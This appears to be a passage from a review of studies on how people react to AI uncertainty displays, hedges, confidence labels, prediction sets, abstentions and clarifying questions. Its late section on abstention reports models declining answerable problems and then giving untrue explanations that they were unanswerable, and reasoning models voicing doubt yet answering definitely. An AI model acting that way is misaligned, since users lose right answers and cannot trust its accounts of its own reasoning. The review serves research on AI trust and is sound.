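The medical experiment compared answers with and without a hedge. *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, 2025) compared low, medium and high levels of expressed uncertainty in a study of 156 people. It used Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a short clue, to simulate decisions made with AI help. Medium uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than high or low uncertainty, whether the AI was more or less accurate.

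The finding suggests that an AI can hedge too much. Strong doubt can make a useful suggestion look worthless, and very little doubt may not prompt any second thoughts. But a moderate tone applied to every suggestion does not help a player choose between them, so players may have performed better without getting better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Trust and performance peaked at the same level of hedging, but this does not show that the extra trust was deserved. Xu and colleagues advise designers to put accuracy first, particularly when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

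People may not read mild hedges as doubt. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants consistently rated the advice as confident whether its wording was firm or tentative. In one tentative answer, the chatbot told the user that a problem was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. "Probably" marks uncertainty, but the diagnosis is still reassuring. The firm and tentative answers dealt with different complaints, so their content may also have influenced the ratings. In serious cases, such as a child with a high fever, people were less willing to follow the advice than its perceived confidence would suggest. They seem to have judged the danger for themselves, without needing the chatbot's wording to alert them.

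### Newer experiments

Two later experiments had different results on whether hedging words help people reject wrong answers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do gave Vietnamese university students a reading question with four options. A prepared answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 always recommended the same wrong option, in either an assertive or a hesitant tone. Of the 49 students who saw the assertive version, 35% chose that wrong option and 45% chose the right one. Of the 30 who saw the hesitant version, 40% chose the wrong option and 30% chose the right one. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

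Nguyen and Do suggest that students may have taken hesitancy as a sign of credibility, although the experiment did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to show whether hedging changed how often students accepted the wrong answer. The rough margin of error runs from a 17-point fall in acceptance to a 27-point rise, which includes the fall of about 15 points in the medical experiment. The students also answered only one question on which the AI was wrong and none on which it was right, so the result cannot show whether hedging affected their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It does give a reason not to assume that the medical result will carry over to other tasks.

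*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports a much clearer effect when researchers hedged only the AI's mistakes, which they could do only because they already knew the right answers. With these hedges, people's acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers went from 79% to 74%, a change that was not significant. With acceptance of right answers as H and of wrong answers as F, d′ is about 0.6 without hedges and 1.1 with them. People plainly understood the wording, since their ratings of the AI's confidence in the hedged answers fell by 50 points.

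The same paper also tested hedges that depended on the model's own uncertainty. About 69% of the hedged answers were wrong. Acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, and acceptance of the right answers that the system hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. None of the differences from the unhedged condition was statistically significant, so the exact sizes mean little. But if the 38-point drop on right answers is even roughly correct, the harm from hedging a right answer can be as large as the benefit from hedging a wrong one. In the medical experiment, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by only three points, perhaps because people there could look the answer up.

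Researchers chose the questions in all of these experiments, and most gave people only a short time with the system. People have more reason to check an answer about their own symptoms, and they may stop noticing a chatbot's hedges after using it every day for a year. Kim and colleagues said their experiment could not capture personal stakes or repeated use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studies how people scrutinise answers in real conversations with language models. Outside the laboratory, however, researchers often don't know which answers were right, so they cannot tell a user who sensibly ignored a hedge from one who missed a warning.

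## Do percentages, labels and highlighted text work better than words?

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" doesn't show how strong the doubt is, as a percentage can, or which part of the answer it concerns, as a highlight can. In most experiments people noticed and reacted to such displays, but there is much less evidence that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence figures

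Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to judge whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many people in ten who shared each fact earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 people. For each person, they gave their own answer, received information from a classifier, then chose between their answer and the classifier's. Half of the workers saw the classifier's confidence, worded as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These figures matched its accuracy well. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

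Workers who saw no confidence figures switched to the classifier's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw figures switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same among workers who had to choose whether to let the classifier decide without seeing its answer. This behaviour, which the paper calls trust, clearly tracked confidence, but the final decisions were no more accurate.

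Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's explanation is that the workers knew too little that the classifier didn't. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the classifier 75%, and the workers did worse in every confidence band. There were only two possible answers, so one side was right in every disagreement, and in each band it was more often the classifier. Switching to the classifier's answer was therefore the better choice on average even at the lowest confidence, and workers who kept their own answers there gained nothing by it. At high confidence there was little to gain, because the workers already mostly agreed with the classifier. For example, if the classifier is right in 95 of 100 such cases and a worker in 85, they can disagree on at most 20.

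When a classifier chooses between two answers, a calibrated confidence figure also can't fall below 50%, because the classifier would then give the other answer. At 55%, following the advice and rejecting it are both about as accurate as guessing. A low figure therefore means that the advice is weak, not that it is probably wrong, and it helps only people who have a more accurate way to decide.

The researchers tried to create such people by training a second classifier that ignored marital status, giving the workers that fact, and telling them that the classifier didn't have it. This made no significant difference, perhaps because marital status added so little information. Without it, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. The experiment also had only 36 people on each side of the main comparison, so it could have missed a gain of a few percentage points. Other results are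 more favourable. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which numerical confidence improved performance.

### Clinicians

Doctors are far more likely than online workers to know things that a model doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions as probabilities, such as the probability of pneumonia. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues found that, when combining the predictions with their own judgment, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and theirs. A radiologist who notices a shadow on a scan and then reads "80%" may treat the two as separate evidence, although the AI may be reacting to the same shadow.

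*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) adds that the radiologists had been told the figures were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgments. Radiologists using AI did so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues recommended giving many cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone.

This is strong evidence that a good probability doesn't automatically lead an expert to a good decision. It is weaker evidence on whether percentages work better than words, because the comparison was with no AI help, not with the same advice in another form. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found in its own experiment that participants similarly neglected AI recommendations that came without figures. The tasks and participants were different, but neglect of the AI evidently doesn't depend on whether its advice is precise.

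*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* offers a more direct comparison of confident and uncertain AI. Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses. When they could see how certain the AI was, their average rating was 7.82 if it was confident and 7.69 if it was uncertain. When they could not see this, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47. The gap was only about 0.06 points wider with the display, and that version also added explanations, so even this small difference is hard to attribute to the display of certainty. The confidence ratings also don't show whether clinicians rejected more of the AI's mistakes.

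### What people think a confidence label means

Percentages and labels work as intended only if people understand them. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about the mock-up conversations on a drug's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to labels because figures seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what the figures measured. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

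These differences can affect what people check. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains ten statements and is marked 85%. Someone who reads the figure as the share of statements that are correct will expect one or two to be wrong and may look for them, while someone who reads it as the probability that the answer is correct may accept or reject the whole answer. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". For this person, a high figure is a reason not to check, even though about one in seven answers with a calibrated 85% is wrong.

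The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they verified answers, much less common than looking for more information online.

Their experiment was much larger than the others in this field, with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. Some participants saw a high or low confidence label, in plain text or in a more prominent speech bubble. Others saw a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons alone, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

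Among participants who saw some sign of confidence, those who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Correctness made about the same difference, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The researchers found no interaction between confidence and correctness, so high confidence raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

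As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the signs of doubt were unrelated to correctness, but the results allow a rough estimate of the effect of better labels. If every right answer carried a high label and every wrong one a low label, and people reacted as they did here, the gap between right and wrong answers would grow from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still only a third of a standard deviation. People who used perfect labels every day would probably learn to give them more weight, which they could not learn to do from a single screenshot.

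The format made little difference. Before participants knew whether the answer was right, those who saw plain-text labels trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw percentages. This contrasts with the interviewees' preference for figures, although "30%" may sound worse than "low confidence". The higher trust doesn't show that labels work better, since lower trust is appropriate when an answer is wrong. The experiment also doesn't show whether words work better than figures, because the only version with verbal doubt also showed sources.

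Once participants learned whether the answer was right, its correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant one. Trust rose by about half a point after right answers and fell by 1.4 points after wrong ones, with larger falls when the wrong answer had carried high confidence. Some of that extra fall is expected, because those participants started with more trust. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots may do better to err on the side of low confidence. That advice protects the chatbot's reputation, but in the hedging experiments misplaced doubt sometimes led people to reject right answers.

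All of these results come from ratings rather than decisions. Participants had no question of their own to answer, nothing to lose and no reason to look anything up, so the small effects may understate how much labels affect someone who has to choose a dose.

### Highlighting words and reasoning steps

Villavicencio and colleagues did measure decisions, in a medical experiment with 192 people in four groups. One group saw no uncertainty, and each of the others saw either the bar for the whole answer, the diagram of the reasoning or the heat map of single words. The table's d′ and c values are calculated from the paper's acceptance rates for right answers (H) and wrong ones (F).

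| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| H | 0.827 | 0.766 | 0.820 | 0.886 |
| F | 0.517 | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.573 |
| d′ | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| c | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

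The paper gives slightly different values for H and F in its text and in its table of results. The values here come from the text because they average out to the overall rates of agreement. The 47% in the earlier comparison with Kim and colleagues' experiment comes from the table, which lists F without a display as 0.472.

Highlighting single words to show uncertainty significantly raised agreement with the AI, by more than five percentage points. People accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. They became readier to accept answers in general (the criterion fell from −0.49 to −0.69) but hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The small rise in d′, which measures that ability, disappears with the paper's other set of values.

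The researchers suggest that word-level cues reassure people about the surrounding text. If only a few words in a paragraph are dark red, a reader may assume that the rest is sound. But these highlights came from token probabilities, so a false claim may have hardly any red. Some participants said the heat map guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

Discrimination was 0.3 lower with the bar for the whole answer than with no display. The rough margin of error is 0.4, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how strongly agreement depended on the AI's correctness. So the bar may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Both the bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers.

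The diagram of reasoning steps mainly led people to check less. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. One participant said there was no need to verify because the AI had summarised "all key information". These people seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for outside sources, though checking less doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the AI more.

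That substitution could be efficient if people save their checks for doubtful answers, and some evidence suggests they did. The diagram group searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group without a display showed no significant difference of this kind. Yet the diagram group accepted about half of the wrong answers, and it was neither more accurate nor significantly faster than the group without a display. People may have searched on the right questions without finding an answer they could understand. One participant described verifying everything carefully and feeling very sure, but got four of the eight questions right.

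The level of detail may not explain the experiment's results, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word highlights used token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used the model's own statements of its confidence. The displays also looked different and invited different kinds of interaction. The researchers chose these differences deliberately, because each level of detail needs its own method in practice. They also left the model's confidence estimates uncorrected, knowing that such estimates are often too high for wrong answers. With better estimates, people might have made better decisions.

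### Highlighting the right code

What a highlight marks can matter more than how it looks. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution written by the AI model Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens the model had been unlikely to generate, and one with highlights on tokens a programmer was likely to change.

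The researchers identified the likely changes by asking nine other programmers to correct the same solutions. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six people who worked on a task had edited. Both methods marked about the same amount of text, but in very different places. In a task about converting numbers to base 7, the solution wrongly added a zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero. The probability-based method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", apparently because the model could have continued in several ways at those points.

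| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit of 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, although the advantage over no highlights fell just short of significance. They also changed 64.7% of the tokens marked by the edit-based method, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when nothing was highlighted. Probability-based highlights made almost no difference to how often programmers changed the marked tokens. One programmer said there were so many of these highlights that they were "noise, so I completely ignored it".

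The share of unit tests (automatic checks of whether the code works) that programmers passed did not differ significantly between displays. But the experiment had only 30 participants, many of whom ran out of time, so it was unlikely to detect even a useful gain. Highlights may also draw attention away from unmarked errors, though the evidence for this is slight. In the base-7 task, deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests but left another fault that the tests didn't cover. Similar numbers of programmers missed that fault with each display, but those with edit-based highlights submitted the faulty code sooner.

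The edit-based highlights were close to an answer key, since they came from people who had already corrected the same code. No ordinary tool has that information about new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that developers could train a general version on records of how programmers edit AI suggestions, but they didn't test one. The experiment's result is best taken as an estimate of what highlights can do when they point to real errors. Like the experiment in which researchers hedged only the AI's mistakes, it shows that people can use accurate information about where the errors are.

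In interviews after the tasks, the programmers generally disliked being shown a single score for a whole block of code because it would not help them find the error. They preferred shading to exact probabilities. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the opposite, probably because they were deciding whether to believe one answer, while the programmers had to find a fault in twenty lines.

Highlights can also change how readily people accept answers, both right and wrong. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting uncertain parts of a language model's answers reduced overreliance but also made people reject more right answers. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, highlights increased overreliance but made people reject fewer right answers. The effect probably depends on how much of the text is marked and how alarming the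 marks look, but neither result on its own shows that highlights help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Lists of possible answers

A model can also show uncertainty with a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90% of the time. The list has one entry when the model's uncertainty is low and more when it is high.

Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets. A developer might start with 99 photographs whose correct labels are known. For each one, the developer calculates a score by subtracting the model's probability for the correct label from one, so a high score means the model did badly. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 90th score in ascending order. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new photograph will include every label with a probability above 0.2. The set would contain only "backpack"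 if the model gave that label 0.95, but both "bottle" and "candle" if it gave them 0.45 and 0.35.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new photographs resemble the 99. But the 90% is an average over all cases, so the rate may be lower for bandages, or for photographs that produce long lists.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets in a preregistered trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in sentences from Wikipedia. They worked without help, with a list that always had three labels, or with a prediction set. The researchers matched the lists and sets so that both contained the right label about equally often, and told participants how often that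 was.

People were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with lists. This is some of the best evidence that people can use a signal of uncertainty, because both formats offered alternatives and the only difference was that the sets varied with the model's confidence. The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single label.

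That last detail suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain. When a set has only one label, people can see which answer the model thinks is best, which they can't do with an unordered list of three. The trial had no group that saw the best answer with a percentage, so it can't show whether sets work better than that more common display. For emotions and names, the model's best answer alone was more accurate than people with sets. In the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points above people with sets.

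Cresswell and colleagues also noticed that people chose an answer from the set about as often as the set contained the right one, for example 92% of the time in the emotion task. They suggest that sets may help people see when to trust the model. But these matching rates don't show whether people chose answers outside the set when it lacked the right one. Someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would also match the 92%, but would reject 11 or 12 sets that contained the right answer for every one that didn't.

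*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 600 participants each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's best answer with a percentage, its ten best answers with percentages, or a prediction set. Most of the images had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the images used to calibrate the sets.

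On ordinary images, the sets were no better than answers with percentages and sometimes worse. This makes sense for the easiest images, because the model's best answer was always right while some sets still contained around 20 labels. The sets helped somewhat on damaged images, especially when the sets were small. Of every 20 of the hardest damaged images, the model's best answer was right for one, its ten best answers included the right label for eight, and the sets included it for 18. But the sets averaged 30 labels for half of these images and 91 for the rest.

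So the sets helped where a confident single answer would usually have misled people. The experiment may slightly overstate their benefit, because the guarantee doesn't extend to damaged images, and in other selections of such images the sets contained the right label only about 80% of the time. A long list also leaves the user to do most of the work of choosing a label. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to use a set, since it doesn't show how probable each entry is. Participants in the experiment didn't seem to notice where the sets helped. When asked what they would pay to keep the display they had used, they offered about the same for each kind and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

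## How do users respond when the AI declines to answer?

When an AI declines to answer, users have even more work to do than when it gives a long list of possible answers. Someone who reads "I don't know" has to look elsewhere, guess or give up, while someone who reads "I'm not sure, but it seems the bridge opened in 1932" can still use the date. Declining to answer removes the risk that users will follow a wrong answer, but it also withholds answers that would have been right.

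*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on language models, also counts refusals over potential harm as abstention, but we can't infer from those refusals how people respond when an AI declines because it doesn't know the answer.

Suppose a system is right on 70 of 100 questions and the user accepts every answer. If the system abstains on 20 questions, 16 of which it would have got wrong, the user avoids 16 errors and loses four right answers. If the user can then correctly answer half of those 20 questions using other sources, the total rises from 70 right answers to 76. If the system instead abstains on 20 questions at random, the user loses 14 right answers, recovers 10 from other sources, and ends with 66. For this user, abstention helps only if other sources are more accurate than the withheld answers.

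In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people who searched the internet without AI answers did better than those who saw unhedged AI answers. But the people who searched had not just seen an AI decline to answer, which may change what people do next. We can't calculate d′ for answers that nobody sees, so experiments on abstention mostly take the questions the system declines to answer and compare people's accuracy with and without its answer.

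### When a classifier leaves the decision to a person

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (*Know What Not To Know*, 2023) asked 108 people to decide whether phrases written by shoppers described a laptop or a jacket. For 20 clear phrases, every group saw the right label suggested by a simulated classifier. For ten ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", one group saw right suggestions, one saw wrong suggestions, and one saw none.

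On the ambiguous phrases, people chose the right label 76% of the time with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. The group with wrong suggestions did significantly worse than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. If people reacted the same way to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, they would choose the right label more often with suggestions than without only if more than about 79% of the suggestions were right.

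The suggestions also seem to have weakened people's own judgment. Without suggestions, people picked the right label 69% of the time. With them, people followed 76% of the right suggestions but also 58% of the wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right labels from wrong ones, was about 1.0 without suggestions and about 0.5 with them. Yet around half of those who saw suggestions on the ambiguous phrases said the suggestions had not influenced them.

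Abstaining did not noticeably reduce how trustworthy people found the classifier. On a seven-point scale, they rated the abstaining version 5.72 for trustworthiness, the version that was always right 5.78, and the version that misled them on every ambiguous phrase 5.88. None of these differences was significant. Participants probably had no way to find out which labels were right, so they could not rate the classifier higher for avoiding mistakes.

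Designers can also choose how much to tell people when a system abstains. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred on all of them because it was too uncertain, and the researchers chose the photographs so that its best guess was right for half. Each photograph came with a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

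People were most accurate when told only that the model had deferred, scoring 61.9%, compared with 58.4% when they got no message. When they saw both the deferral and the prediction, which is close to seeing a hedged answer, they scored about 59%, based on the published averages. In this task, withholding the doubtful answer worked slightly better than showing it with a warning.

Bondi and colleagues found that people and the model tended to fail on the same photographs. When the model was right, people often saw the animal on their own, so showing its prediction without a deferral message raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the model was wrong, people were already guessing, and its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. The researchers suspect the deferral message helped because people took it as a sign of a hard photograph and concentrated more, but they did not record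 how long people looked at the photographs.

Clinicians responded less well in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 259 clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI separately scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which could occur in any combination. After three cases without AI, one group saw all the scores. Because the researchers knew the diagnoses, they could replace wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you" for the other group. They also withheld a few right scores from this group to imitate an imperfect system.

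The table covers only the diagnoses for which the researchers had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians seem to have become worse at recognising who needed treatment, not just more reluctant to treat, since reluctance would also have reduced unneeded treatments below the level without AI. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the worse results.

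Before starting the AI cases, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the AI had ruled out the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still read it that way, or that the visible scores drew attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. A chatbot that answers three parts of a question and abstains on the fourth could cause a similar problem if the reader forgets the fourth.

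### "I am unable to answer that question"

In conversation, people may judge an abstention against the answer they hoped to get. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults 18 general-knowledge questions each, with replies prepared in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies were true and others were made up but plausible. One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two per person, and two groups saw four. Two of the four groups with abstentions saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a nearly identical sentence. The other two also saw a reason, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that the information it found conflicted.

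Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply and the accuracy of every answer, both from 1 to 5.

| Abstentions seen | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: invented answers | Satisfaction: abstentions | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
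| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

People rated invented answers as clearly less accurate than true ones, by 0.75 to 0.92 points, but were far more satisfied with an invented answer than with an abstention. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions by 0.68 points when people saw two of them, but by only 0.18 points, which was not significant, when they saw four. Even with reasons, the group that saw two abstentions was slightly less satisfied across all 18 replies than the group that saw none (3.21 against 3.38). This difference is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and only just significant. The low ratings for the two abstentions are enough to explain it, so there is no sign that abstentions made people less satisfied with the other answers.

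Admitting ignorance on some questions did not make the system's other answers more credible either, though it might have suggested that the system answered only when it had good grounds. People rated those answers, true or invented, about as accurate as the answers of a system that always responded. They also thought the system was no more confident in them. Overall opinions of the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

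Nahar and colleagues expected abstentions to bother people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong wish for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. These people disliked individual abstentions no more than others did, but they rated the system that always answered 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that abstained. Other participants showed no such difference. People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from invented ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than invented ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need for closure.

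Participants rated the accuracy of invented answers at about 3.1, the middle of the scale, so many probably thought the answers might be right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer an answer they know to be false. The researchers also measured satisfaction with "the AI's answer", and an abstention doesn't contain one. They rotated the abstentions across questions regardless of difficulty, so some people may have seen the system decline a question they could answer themselves, which looks worse than declining a hard one. Still, a developer who trained a model on ratings like these would reward it for guessing.

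The experiment also didn't measure what people did after an abstention. *Learning from AVA* (2026) offers some hints from users of a research assistant for policy and development work. One said that even an "I don't know" was very useful, and some saw abstentions as protection against made-up answers. Another said that after repeated abstentions "I'm just going to go and use Google". That may be a good result for the user if the search finds a reliable source, even if it looks like a failure of the product. A third wanted the assistant to point to a place that might have the answer, as a helpful colleague would.

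### Does "I don't know" mean the model doesn't know?

People can benefit from abstentions only if the withheld answers were likely to be wrong. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested this condition with 1,000 logic problems, each with some facts and a conclusion that was definitely true or false. Three lightweight commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, got 79% right on average when they had to choose between "True" and "False". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell to about 60%.

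For every 100 problems, the new option to abstain therefore removed about 15 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The remaining answers were more reliable, with about 91% right. So the models were more likely to abstain on problems they would have got wrong, but users also lost many right answers.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing gives 50%, so a model that knew the answer to a third of these problems and guessed the rest would score about the same. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real doubt.

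Other results show more clearly that the wording of the question matters. The models abstained almost as often when the third option was an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and one wrote that it was choosing the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Any third option seems to have been enough for them to abstain. In 40.6% of abstentions, an automated check found that the model's written reasoning had already reached the right conclusion. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation was that the problem was unanswerable at least 94% of the time, although every problem had an answer. The reasons that made abstentions more acceptable to people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment may therefore be untrue when a real model gives them.

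The problem may be limited to certain questions and models. On ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions, the same models chose "Unknown" less than 8% of the time. In one family of models, training to follow instructions increased abstention, but this increase had largely disappeared in the biggest versions. Ling and colleagues didn't test open-ended questions, the kind people usually ask a chatbot.

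In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) documented the opposite failure, where AI models answer even though no definite answer is possible. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets that include questions with no known answer, a false premise or an essential fact missing. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The researchers counted "I don't know", a caveat or a request for the missing fact as abstention.

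None of the 20 models tested abstained reliably on every kind of question, and larger versions of the same model did barely better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt but ended in a definite answer, the reverse of what Ling and colleagues found. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention.

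The models in that benchmark, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now several generations old, so the scores are only a starting point for judging current chatbots. The newer models that Ling and colleagues tested chose "Unknown" far more often on problems that couldn't be decided than on those that could. But more abstention isn't always an improvement. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which the model with the lowest rate of invented answers also declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

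### Asking a question instead

Some questions are unanswerable only because the user left something out. The dog's owner could give its weight if the chatbot asked, and neither would have to guess. But Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that clarifying questions also change how closely people read the answer that follows.

The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. A brief listed fixed requirements, such as installation within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then followed their choices. Each participant saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

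| | No clarifying questions | Two clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted unchanged (H) | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged (F) | 39% | 52% |
| d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.38 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| "The assistant understood" my needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

People became more willing to accept both sound and faulty answers, and barely better at telling them apart. Their trust in the assistant did not change significantly, but they felt less need to double-check. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers now matched people's preferences and fewer participants asked for changes on those grounds. In the experiment, where two in every three answers were faulty, the change in acceptance lowered the share of good decisions from 61% to 57%. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, the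 same acceptance rates would raise it from 61% to 73%.

After clarifying questions, people were also more likely to accept a faulty answer if the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). For instance, an answer might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether people relaxed because they had been asked or because the answer visibly followed their choice. Either way, a dog owner who has just told a chatbot their pet's weight may be less likely to check the dose.

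## Does it matter whether the displayed confidence is accurate, and can users tell?

Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and displays 70% confidence on every answer. It is calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user with time to check only 40 answers can't use the figure to choose which ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such a system has no calibration error even though its right and wrong answers get identical scores.

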